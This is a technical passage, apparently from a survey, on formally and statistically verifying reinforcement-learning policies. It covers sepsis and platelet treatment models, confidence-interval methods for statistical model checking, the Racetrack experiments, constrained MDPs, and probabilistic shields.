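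In the platelet study, which used a 5 to 1 penalty, model checking uncovered a risk that the score obscured. In the sepsis study, the reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, the average return is the survival probability. A model checker can only confirm a good estimate of that probability, but it can add information about how patients fare and what treatment they get along the way.

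In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) first checked the full model to find the limits for every possible policy. "Severe organ failure" here means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard scale for organ damage. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

| Outcome | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
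|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Severe organ failure at some point | 0.4428 | not reported |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | not reported |

These bounds are useful for judging an agent. Random treatment achieves a survival rate of 0.78 and even the worst policy reaches 0.633, so an agent that scores 0.78 does no better on survival than random treatment. The bounds are less informative about the disease. Gross calls low blood pressure unavoidable for at least 53% of patients, but that figure includes every patient who arrives with low blood pressure, regardless of treatment. "Low" also means the bottom quarter of the values in the model, not a medical threshold.

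### The trained sepsis policy

Gross's trained network reaches a survival probability of 0.8751, exactly the optimum. This is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it seems, because Storm had already computed an optimal policy and the network first learned to copy it. During the 25,000 training runs that followed, a safeguard replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Five common algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues ran without such help reached average survival rates between 0.79 and 0.86 after hundreds of thousands of runs.

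The chain of the trained policy has all 717 states of the full model, including a starting state that Gross added, because a patient's condition can develop in almost any direction under any treatment. Only the number of transitions falls, from 112,821 to 35,045. The full model was small enough to check, so the sepsis study demonstrates the tool but did not require it.

Gross used the chain to find out how the policy treats patients:

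- 21.6% of patients survive without ever getting fluids or vasopressors. They may have had other treatment, such as antibiotics, which the model does not include as an action.
- 54.1% get the highest level of fluids without vasopressors at some point.
- 10.3% get the highest level of both at some point. The network chooses this treatment in only 2.8% of states, so a count of states would have understated how many patients it affects.

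A survival rate alone could not have shown any of this, because two policies with the same rate may differ greatly in how many patients they give the most aggressive treatment.

The most worrying result is that in 93.4% of states, the input with the most influence on the network's choice is the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This does not hurt the network's performance within the model, because the model contains only about 700 typical patients, one for each state, and the network can use the last dose to help tell them apart. A real patient could have the same last dose as one of these typical patients but be in a very different condition, and the survival probability of 0.8751 does not account for this.

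### From the model to a hospital

Both studies are good evidence that the method works with models built from real data, runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and provides information that an average score does not. Neither gives evidence that its policy would be safe in a hospital. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the sepsis model to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning and leaves medical interpretation to others.

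Some of the reasons are specific to sepsis. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since. About 700 states cannot capture everything that matters about a patient. COOL-MC also handles only policies without memory, whereas doctors consider a patient's history.

The four-hour blocks are another simplification. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within one block, the model may not record it. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. When they trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which describes a simulated trial, reports that policies trained on fixed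 time steps can perform poorly with irregular ones, and that the usual tests on past records do not detect this. Model checking cannot detect it either if the model uses the same steps.

A checker can also detect other dangers if someone specifies them. Choudhary and colleagues point out that doctors should change a vasopressor dose gradually, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. They add that a policy based only on the current state may change the dose abruptly and often. If the state also recorded the last vasopressor level, a modeller could assign each large jump a cost of 1 and compute the probability that a patient survives with at most two such jumps. Doctors should choose this limit and decide which jumps count as large, and Gross recommends involving them in writing such requirements.

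## Evidence from simulated runs

Gross could check the platelet and sepsis policies exhaustively because their chains were small. For many agents, the only model is a simulator, a program that generates one run at a time, and some complete models have billions of states. A tester can still use statistical model checking, which means running the policy many times, recording how each run turns out, and calculating how far the observed frequency of an outcome may be from its true probability.

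For the robot with a battery of 3 units, each simulated run starts at a closed door and ends when the door opens or the robot has too little energy for another try. After many runs with the same policy, the share of runs in which the door opened estimates the probability in P≥0.9 [ F energy≤3 open ]. A confidence interval around the estimate shows its uncertainty. At 95% confidence, if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

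### How many runs are enough

Okamoto proved in 1959 that the estimate is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of runs k satisfies

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. Dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The formula does not include the number of states, so the door needs as many runs as a model with billions of states. Because the formula squares the error, reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many runs, or 1.84 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of runs.

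An error of 0.01 is far too coarse for measuring rare failures. A policy that fails once in 200 runs and one that fails once in 10,000 could both get a failure-rate interval from 0 to 0.01.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against Okamoto's bound for estimating probabilities and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of each possible number of successes. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs. That worst case occurs when the probability is near one half. Near 0 or 1 the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval. If none of k runs fails, the upper limit for the failure probability p comes from

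(1 − p)ᵏ = δ/2, so p ≈ ln(2/δ) / k.

A tester who plans 3,688 runs and sees no failure can put the failure probability below 0.001. Okamoto's bound would require 1.84 million runs for the same conclusion. But even the better method needs 3.7 million runs without a failure to put the probability below one in a million.

Researchers often evaluate an agent on about a hundred runs, which is very few for estimating how often it goes over budget. If ten of the hundred runs do, as in Tetteh and Fleming's example, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share is 4.9% to 17.6%.

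### Intervals that miss too often

The confidence interval in most statistics textbooks is the observed average plus or minus about two standard errors. If a policy succeeds in all 100 test runs, the observed spread is zero and the interval shrinks to the single number 1. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of succeeding in all 100, and the textbook interval then excludes its true success rate of 0.99. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result is 0.964 to 1.

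Textbook intervals of this kind reach their stated confidence only on average over all possible true probabilities, whereas a sound method must reach it for every one. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of the available tools. Of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those used Okamoto's bound. Ten tools could keep sampling until the interval was narrow enough, but only two used a sound method to do so.

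If a tester recalculates the interval after every run and stops as soon as it looks good enough, the stopping time depends on the data, and even a Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guarantee. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mistake in most earlier work on MDPs with unknown probabilities. The paper explains the problem with the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that as the number of runs t grows, the observed frequency will almost surely stray repeatedly outside any band around the true success probability whose width shrinks like 1/√t. For example, if a policy succeeds with probability exactly 0.9, a tester who keeps adding runs will eventually get a textbook interval that lies entirely above 0.9.

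Choosing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem. A tester can also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, so the tester can stop at any time without invalidating the result. Kueffner and colleagues built confidence sequences into a tool that needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

Checking many properties creates a similar problem, because one of twenty intervals at 95% confidence may well be wrong. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) divides the permitted error probability, δ, among all the intervals. With twenty properties, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 for each, and Okamoto's bound rises from 18,445 to about 33,400 runs. The same runs can be used to check all twenty properties.

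The correction matters more when sampling happens while an agent is learning. *RECREG* (2026) allows an action only after exact or statistical model checking has estimated the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a limited number of steps. The statistical version uses a form of Okamoto's bound to set its sample size. Estimating the risk to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take 18,445 simulated paths for a single decision. Keeping all the estimates for a thousand decisions within that error, with the same overall confidence, would take about 53,000 paths per decision.

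### Why an average is harder to estimate

Suppose every run in a large sample has a cost of about 3 units. The true average may be about 3, but it may also be about a million if one run in a billion has a cost of 10¹⁵ units and the sample doesn't include it. No number of ordinary runs can rule this out, because an even rarer run with an even higher cost would have the same effect. So no statistical method can give a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which states an error and a confidence, for the average when the cost has no known upper limit and nothing else is known about it.

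Budde and colleagues illustrate this with a chain whose mean reward is 1, nearly all of it from a large reward that occurs in one run in a thousand. They calculated a textbook 95% confidence interval from each set of 500 runs, and it contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. This matches the probability that a set of 500 runs includes at least one with the large reward, which is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

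A budget question avoids this weakness. "Did the run stay within 3 units?" has a yes-or-no answer, so a run that uses 10¹⁵ units counts as one failure. If such runs happen once in a billion, they change the probability of staying within budget by one billionth. Clopper-Pearson intervals for this probability require no assumption about how many units a run can use.

Even with a known maximum, estimating a mean usually takes more runs than estimating a probability. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, the total cost of a run is at most 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which extends Okamoto's bound to quantities between a and b, multiplies the required number of runs by (b − a)². Estimating the mean cost to within 1 unit then takes 1.84 million runs, while estimating the share of runs that exceed the budget of 25 to within one percentage point takes 9,701.

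### Bounding every budget at once

For averages, Budde and colleagues recommend a result from the 1950s that statistical model checkers had not used before, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW). Let F(x) be the probability that a run costs at most x, and F̂(x) the share of the k sampled runs that do. Then

P( supₓ |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²),

where sup stands for the largest gap at any budget x. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for k gives Okamoto's bound again. So 18,445 runs, which Okamoto's bound requires for one budget, are enough to estimate the probability of staying within every possible budget, all to within 0.01 at the same time. If only one budget matters, Clopper-Pearson is still cheaper.

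The inequality puts a band around the observed curve, and the band's edges give limits on the average cost. For the lower limit, the tester replaces the costs of the highest-cost share ε of runs with the lowest possible cost. For the upper limit, the tester replaces the costs of the lowest-cost share ε with the highest possible cost. The resulting interval always fits inside the one from Hoeffding's inequality and can be half as wide. On 44 test cases with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were 1.72 times as wide on average.

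The upper limit requires a maximum possible cost. If a run has a maximum number of steps, the tester can use that number times the largest cost per step. The energy used until the door opens has no maximum, because the robot can always fail again. Budde and colleagues proved that sound estimates are possible even without a maximum, given bounds on the number of states, the largest reward and the smallest probability. Very long runs are so unlikely that a tester can cut them off with little effect on the average. But the cut-off from the proof is too long to use in practice. For a chain with five states, a smallest probability of 0.05 and a reward of at most 1 per state, it exceeds 500 million steps, even if the tester accepts an error of 1 from the cut-off.

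Their practical method gives only a lower limit on the average, calculated by counting the fraction ε of runs with the highest totals as zero. In their experiments, the gap between this limit and the true average shrank by a factor of 2.6 for every tenfold increase in runs. A guaranteed minimum is useful for a reward, but a quantity that should stay low, such as energy use, needs a guaranteed maximum. Knowing that a robot uses at least 2.4 units of energy on average doesn't show how large a battery it needs.

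A simulation experiment tested whether unsound intervals cause errors on ordinary models. It capped the number of steps in the 44 test cases and calculated 5,000 intervals for each, at 95% confidence. The methods with a fixed sample size used 1,000 runs per interval.

| Method | Cases with a hit rate below 95% | Of these, statistically significant | Lowest hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 31 | 10 | 90.8% |
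| Student's t, a variant for small samples | 32 | 9 | 90.2% |
| Textbook interval, stopping when narrow enough | 24 | 16 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding, fixed number of runs | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| DKW | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |

With a fixed number of runs, the textbook interval contained the true value 94.6% of the time on average, which is accurate enough for a developer comparing two training settings. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much riskier, since in the worst case the intervals missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. Hoeffding's method is sound but can be slow. When the tester fixed the error in advance, it ran past a ten-minute limit in 39 of the 44 cases.

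The band also bounds every quantile. For the robot that always tries fast, a million runs give a band of about ±0.0014. The true probability of staying within 4 units is 0.96, and within 6 units it is 0.992, so both edges of the band would almost certainly cross 0.99 at 6 units. With 18,445 runs, the only upper limit for the 0.99 quantile would be the highest cost in the sample.

As of September 2025, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues knew of no statistical model checker that could estimate anything other than probabilities and averages (*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, 2025). They added quantiles and conditional value-at-risk to their tool, modes. In an example with 17 billion states, modes placed the 0.3 quantile between 10 and 11 after 1,000 runs, but could give only a lower bound of 11.82 for the average.

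They also bound conditional value-at-risk from above and below, but only for rewards, where the worst runs have the lowest totals. For costs, an upper bound again requires a known maximum.

### A car on a racetrack

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Timo Gros and co-authors introduced statistical model checking of trained neural networks. Their test case is Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car starts from rest on a grid and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network picks one of nine changes to the car's velocity. With probability 0.2 the change fails and the car keeps its old velocity, as it might on a slippery road.

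In training, the networks earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for crashing. With larger penalties, they learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they learned to crash quickly.

In each simulated run, modes used the network to choose an action at every step. It estimated the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal, each to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The researchers repeated this from every cell of each track, with the car starting at rest, and mapped the results by colour. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track but above 0.5 over large areas of the other two.

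The maps revealed faults that were not visible in the average return. On one track, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 runs slightly raised the average return, but the probability of reaching the goal dropped below 0.25 in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line happened to find the goal by the lower route and never learned to drive on the upper part. Training from random cells produced much more robust networks.

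The researchers also made the road more slippery than in training, so that half of all velocity changes failed. Even a perfect driver would crash more often on such a road, so they used an exhaustive model checker to compute the best possible result. The network came close to that result only near the goal line.

Later experiments enlarged one track up to five times in each direction, which raised the number of states to almost 150 million. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, though each run took longer because the track was longer. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their results varied more. Networks that drive badly nearly always crash and those that drive well nearly always arrive, so a few runs are enough to judge them. Covering the whole map still took a lot of computation because every cell needed its own estimate, and the experiments used 158,377 processing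 hours in total.

### Agents without a formal model

Racetrack still required a formal model of the task. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out this limitation, but also notes that the method needs no access to the network's internals. Most reinforcement learning benchmarks are ordinary programs that share an interface called Gymnasium, with one function to start a run and another to carry out an action. In August 2025 Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues presented *PyDSMC*, a tool that works with any such program.

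Gros and colleagues used it to test how well training curves, the usual evidence in papers about new algorithms, reflect what an agent can do. They repeatedly paused training to evaluate the current network in separate runs. The training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval from these runs. Like the platelet policy's training score, the curve comes from a network that is still changing and acting partly at random. The curve also peaked at a different point in training than the evaluation results did, so a developer who kept the network from the curve's peak would have got one that performed well below the best available. They did find cases where the curve was accurate, but only after looking for them.

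A network's accuracy on single decisions can also be misleading, as it was for Gross's small networks. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, trained networks to imitate a slow planning algorithm in the games Frozen Lake and Pac-Man. They used both accuracy and statistical model checking of whole runs to decide whether a network needed more training data.

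Gros and colleagues tested agents on eight benchmarks, and some of the results show what an average leaves out:

- In a grid world with moving obstacles, the agent's average discounted return was only 0.14. It reached the goal in 49% of runs and had an estimated collision probability of 0.0. It apparently avoided collisions by standing still until time ran out.
- A simulated cheetah had an average return of 3,247, but about 0.9% of its runs ended with a negative total. The interval for that share was 0.5% to 1.3%.
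- In the Atari game Breakout, the average score over 10,000 runs was 25.81, and the DKW interval extended from 24.84 to 37.54.

The Breakout interval is lopsided because the highest possible score is 864. With 10,000 runs, ε is about 0.0136, so the upper limit has to allow for 1.36% of games having a perfect score, which adds 11.7 points. The method requires this allowance even if the agent never came near such a score.

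The cheetah result is close to a reward-bounded property, since it is the probability that the accumulated reward ends below a limit. PyDSMC lets users write such properties as a short function that examines a finished run, so "the run used at most 500 units of energy" would be just as easy to write. For a four-legged robot, the reported average control cost is 502, with a standard deviation of 209. The same runs could have shown how often the cost exceeds 700.

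PyDSMC uses the textbook methods by default, and users have to request the sound ones. For the collision probability, it printed an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. A textbook interval has zero width when no run has failed, even after only a few runs. After 1,000 runs without a collision, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would still be 0.37%.

### Sampling or listing every state

| | Exhaustive check | Simulated runs |
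|---|---|---|
| Requires | a model with all probabilities | a simulator |
| Memory | grows with the number of reachable states | constant |
| Result | exact, apart from numerical error | an interval that may be wrong, for example in 5% of cases |
| Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million | no extra effort | at least 3.7 million runs |
| Finding the best possible policy | yes, if the full model fits in memory | no guarantee |

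Sampling would have been enough to find the main fault in the platelet policy. With 9,701 simulated 100-day periods, a tester could have estimated its 2.9% stockout probability to within about 0.35 percentage points. Plain sampling could not practically measure the risk under the best possible policy, because a stockout would occur in only about 3 in 10 billion runs. Special simulation methods, some of which are available in modes, concentrate on paths that lead toward a rare event.

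The faster method depends on the size of the chain. The taxi's policy could reach only 252 states, so COOL-MC needed 252 evaluations of the network, and a few dozen simulated runs would have needed more. On the 12×12 obstacle grid, where Storm failed, 9,701 runs of 100 steps would need at most 970,100 evaluations. That is slightly fewer than COOL-MC needed for the smaller 10×10 grid, and this maximum would not rise on a larger grid.

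To estimate whether an agent *ever* reaches its goal by simulation, the tester has to decide when to treat a run that has not reached it as one that never will. In the Racetrack experiments, modes stopped runs after 10,000 steps. Kueffner and colleagues use a coin to show that there is no general rule for choosing this cutoff. If heads has any chance at all, repeated tossing will eventually produce it with probability 1, and otherwise the probability is 0, but even a million tails in a row cannot settle which is true. The problem does not arise when the agent must reach the goal within a budget and every step uses up some of it.

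Sampling is weakest at judging what other policies could achieve. D'Argenio and colleagues use the tool modes to draw random policies, each stored as a single 32-bit number, and estimate how well each one does. This works on models too large for Storm. In finite time, however, it can show only that a result is achievable, since the best policy may not be among those drawn. A random policy that ran out of platelets less often than the trained network would be good evidence that the network's risk was avoidable, but the network could still be far from the best even if a thousand random policies all did worse.

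## Experiments that build the bound into training

The checks described so far come after training, when a developer can only reject a bad agent or start again. A developer can also build the bound into training. The finished agent usually still needs a check, because most training methods either bound the wrong quantity or satisfy the right bound only approximately.

### A limit on the average cost

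Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses constrained MDPs. A constrained MDP has a cost function C alongside the reward function R, and a budget d. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define the task as finding the policy that

maximises E[ Σ γᵗ R ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C ] ≤ d.

Suppose the robot at the door should open it as quickly as possible, using at most 3 units of energy on average. A fast try takes 10 seconds and a careful one 30. Always fast is the quickest policy and uses 2.5 units on average, so it solves the problem. Its energy use varies from run to run:

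| Energy used | 2 units | 4 units | 6 units | 8 units or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 80% | 16% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

One run in five uses more than 3 units, but the many runs that use only 2 offset this in the average. Choosing a different limit doesn't help, because "always fast" has a lower average than "always careful" and so can meet any average limit that "always careful" can.

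The usual training method turns the limit into a penalty, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sauté RL*. Training subtracts λ points from the reward for each unit of cost, raises λ while the average cost is over the budget, and lowers it otherwise. The penalty is the same for the first unit of cost in a run as for the last, so the agent has no reason to become more careful as the budget runs low. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), another common algorithm, applies the limit directly at each update, but it also limits only the average cost.

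A different choice of cost brings the constrained MDP closer to a reward-bounded property. Berducci and Grosu assign a cost of 1 to a step that violates a safety requirement, which ends the run, and 0 to every other step. Without discounting, the average total cost of a run is the probability of a violation, so the constraint limits that probability. If the state records how much of the budget the agent has used, a modeller can assign the cost of 1 to the step that exceeds the budget. Discounting weakens the limit because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 would allow violations after a hundred steps in 2.7% of runs.

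Berducci and Grosu also build a safety check into training. Their algorithm estimates a new policy's costs from data that another policy collected, and returns the new policy only if a statistical test gives high confidence that the policy meets the safety thresholds.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes, much like the stock described earlier. The budget starts at d, and each step's cost reduces it. While z is at least 0, the agent gets its normal task reward. Once z is negative, it instead gets a fixed penalty n at each step. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so any standard algorithm can train on it. They implemented the change as a wrapper around the environment and used it with five algorithms.

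As n grows, the optimal values provably approach those of a problem in which overspending carries an infinite penalty. An optimal policy with a finite cost in that limiting problem stays within the budget with probability 1. The proof doesn't cover tasks in which random events can use up the budget whatever the agent does, or training that doesn't reach an optimal policy.

In one of their experiments, agents had to balance a double pendulum, two poles joined end to end, with a budget of 40. Agents trained with an average limit met it by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so costs varied widely between runs. With n = 100, the agent that observed its remaining budget had an average cost of 37.7, and a cost of at most 39.7 in 95% of runs. When the researchers removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget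 unused and did considerably worse at the task.

An agent that observes its budget can also adapt to a new one. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with 40 or 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some runs exceeded the budget. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training run reduced these overruns.

Two other tasks allow a comparison with stricter and looser limits. In one, a robot arm must reach a target with a budget of 10. In the other, a robot drives to a goal near an unsafe area and incurs a cost for every step inside it, with a budget of 20. The figures were recorded during training.

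| Training method | Arm: average cost | Arm: 90% quantile | Arm: 99% quantile | Driving: average cost | Driving: 90% quantile | Driving: 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52 | 55.08 |
| Average limit (CPO) | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52 | 58.04 |
| Limit on the worst 1% | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0 | 33.02 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

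In the driving task, CPO keeps its average cost within the limit of 20, but at least one run in ten has a cost of 52 or more. The comparison is a little unfair to CPO, because an agent trained without any limit also averages less than 20, so CPO had nothing to correct. In the arm task, which is a better test, CPO cut the average cost from 18.15 to 9.95, just under the limit, but more than a tenth of its runs still exceeded the limit.

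Letting the agent observe the budget worked best on both tasks, and it lowered the driving agent's task score only from 2.89 to 2.77. The 99% quantile of the driving agent's cost was 0, so at most 1% of its runs had any cost. For the average over all runs to be 0.19, those runs must have averaged at least 19 units, nearly the whole budget. Sootla and colleagues report that a few runs exceeded the budget, so the method did not achieve the probability of 1 from the proof. In separate evaluations, they tested each trained network on 100 runs, but even 100 runs without a violation would only put that network's failure probability below 3.6%.

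Later work, including that of Ávila Pires and colleagues, is theoretical. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to agents that run forever and are judged by their long-run average. A fixed total budget does not suit such agents because any regular cost eventually exhausts it.

### Limiting the worst runs

Another way to strengthen the limit is to apply it to conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst runs. Chow and colleagues trained agents this way in 2017. If X is the total cost of a run and α the share of runs that count as the worst, the constraint is

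ν + E[ max(0, X − ν) ] / α ≤ d,

and training chooses the number ν along with the policy. For the always-fast robot and the worst 5% of runs, the best ν is 4. The robot uses more than 4 units in 4% of runs, by 2.5 units on average, so the expected excess is 0.1. Dividing by 0.05 and adding 4 gives 6.

A policy that meets this constraint also satisfies a reward-bounded property. If the worst 5% of runs average at most d, then at least 95% of all runs stay within d. The converse is false. The always-careful robot stays within 3 units in 95% of runs, but its worst 5% average 6.16 units. The constraint can therefore safely replace a budget, though it is sometimes stricter than necessary.

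Sootla and colleagues sorted recent training runs by cost and used the average of the worst 1% in place of the overall average. This estimate is noisy because the worst 1% of a hundred runs is a single run.

As the table shows, the method greatly reduced costs in the driving task but did not meet its own limit of 20. The 99% quantile was 33.02, so the worst 1% of runs had a cost of at least 33 on average. In the arm task, more than a tenth of runs exceeded the cost limit. Part of the reason may be that the agent did not observe the cost it had already accumulated.

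### Shields that block risky actions

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that is too dangerous. Unlike a penalty, it also protects the agent during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) built shields with a model checker and tried them on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

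The researchers first watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each ghost went in each direction, depending on roughly where the player was. From these frequencies they built an MDP that contains the positions of the player and the ghosts but not the dots, which don't affect the danger. This reduced a typical maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². For each possible move, Storm then calculated the lowest probability of getting caught within the next ten steps. To keep this feasible, they split the MDP into pieces of about a million states and considered each ghost separately.

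The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won in training, no shield | Games won in training, with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
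| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

These figures cover 300 training games per maze. The benefit shrinks as ghosts are added because they can surround the player, and a shield that looks only ten steps ahead reacts too late. Even in the largest maze, the average score rose from −129 to 340 because the player survived longer and collected more dots.

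### Why safe steps do not add up to a safe run

Jansen and colleagues point out that their risk figures assume the safest choices from the next step onward. An agent that keeps taking the riskiest allowed action can face a much higher risk. If every step adds a risk of 0.5%, the total risk after 100 steps is 39%.

A threshold for single steps can also be too strict. Suppose the robot at the door has 5 units of energy and may fail to open the door in at most 10% of runs. Two fast tries are acceptable, because both fail in only 4% of runs. But a shield with a threshold of 10% per decision would block the second try, because the risk of failure is 20% once the first try has failed.

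Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield cannot, in general, block every unacceptable policy without interfering with acceptable ones. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room, and each room has a safe path and a shortcut that always damages the robot. The limit on the probability of damage is 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms is therefore acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in damage. When the robot is about to take the shortcut in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the shortcut in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy, and if it blocks neither, it lets the unacceptable one through. If the limit is 0, the shield can avoid both errors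 by blocking both shortcuts.

Heck and colleagues accept some interference with the agent in return for a guaranteed limit on the probability of harm. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then tries adding the agent's past decisions from a log, one at a time. After each addition, it recomputes the highest probability of harm any permitted policy could cause and keeps the addition only if this stays within the limit. In the example, whichever shortcut comes first in the log uses up all the permitted risk.

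They tested this on a power-management task, in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. An older shield, which limits the added risk per step, left the probability at 0.479 with limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 because it never blocked anything. For the same limits, the new shield reduced the probability to 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097, and allowed 79%, 85% and 91% of the agent's chosen actions. A classical shield that permits no avoidable risk allowed 77%. The per-step shield did better in a few cases, where it happened to stay within the limit and interfered less.

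The new shield can also learn while the agent is running, but it may update only between runs. If it updated during a run, one version could allow the left shortcut and the next version the right one, so the agent could take both even though each version is safe on its own.

As long as such a shield stays switched on and its model is correct, the network doesn't need a separate check for the property the shield enforces. Two other papers deal with the need for a model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to learn the model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses agents that learn only from recorded data.

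### Training on temporal-logic tasks

A developer can also use a formula directly in training. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a pit with probability at least 0.5. Their algorithm takes the formula into account every time it improves the policy. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, so a very different policy might still earn more. Their version of PCTL has step bounds but no reward bounds, so a budget would have to be part of the state.

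More often the formula replaces the reward altogether. Researchers usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs with operators such as "eventually", "until" and "always", and train the agent to maximise the probability that a run satisfies it. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks which parts of the task are complete during a run. The agent's state then includes the automaton's state, and the agent earns a reward when the automaton signals success.

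All-or-nothing rewards are rare early in training, when the agent seldom completes anything. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives partial credit instead, scoring how well a run satisfies the formula on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for "eventually at the goal" is the closest the agent has come so far, and the score for "always" is the worst value so far. In the paper's experiments, agents with partial credit completed at least as much of the task as agents with all-or-nothing rewards, and in some environments they completed more and learned faster. However, partial credit also rewards an agent for almost finishing, so a high score does not establish that the agent satisfies the formula with high probability.

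### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

Training on a formula could make a later check unnecessary if it came with a PAC guarantee, meaning that after a number of training steps that can be calculated in advance, the policy is nearly optimal with a stated confidence. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this is possible for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, and only for those. Rajeev Alur and co-authors proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

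The proof uses two environments that look the same to the agent. Each has a door with a red and a blue button. In one, each press of the red button opens the door with a tiny probability p, and each press of the blue button locks it forever with probability p. In the other, the colours are reversed. An agent that keeps pressing the correct button eventually opens the door with probability 1, while one that keeps pressing the wrong button never opens it. If p is one in a billion, a million practice presses have only a 0.1% chance of producing any effect, so the agent almost certainly has to guess. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because p could be even smaller.

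An energy budget removes this difficulty. Suppose each press uses 1 unit of energy and the agent has 100 units. If p is one in a billion, even the right button opens the door within the budget only about once in ten million runs, so guessing wrong makes almost no difference. If p is 0.01, the right choice matters, but a thousand practice presses are practically certain to reveal it. When every step uses at least some fixed amount of energy, a budget settles each run within a fixed number of steps, as explained earlier, so the formula is learnable by the theorem. If pressing used no energy, the number of presses would have no limit and the difficulty would return.

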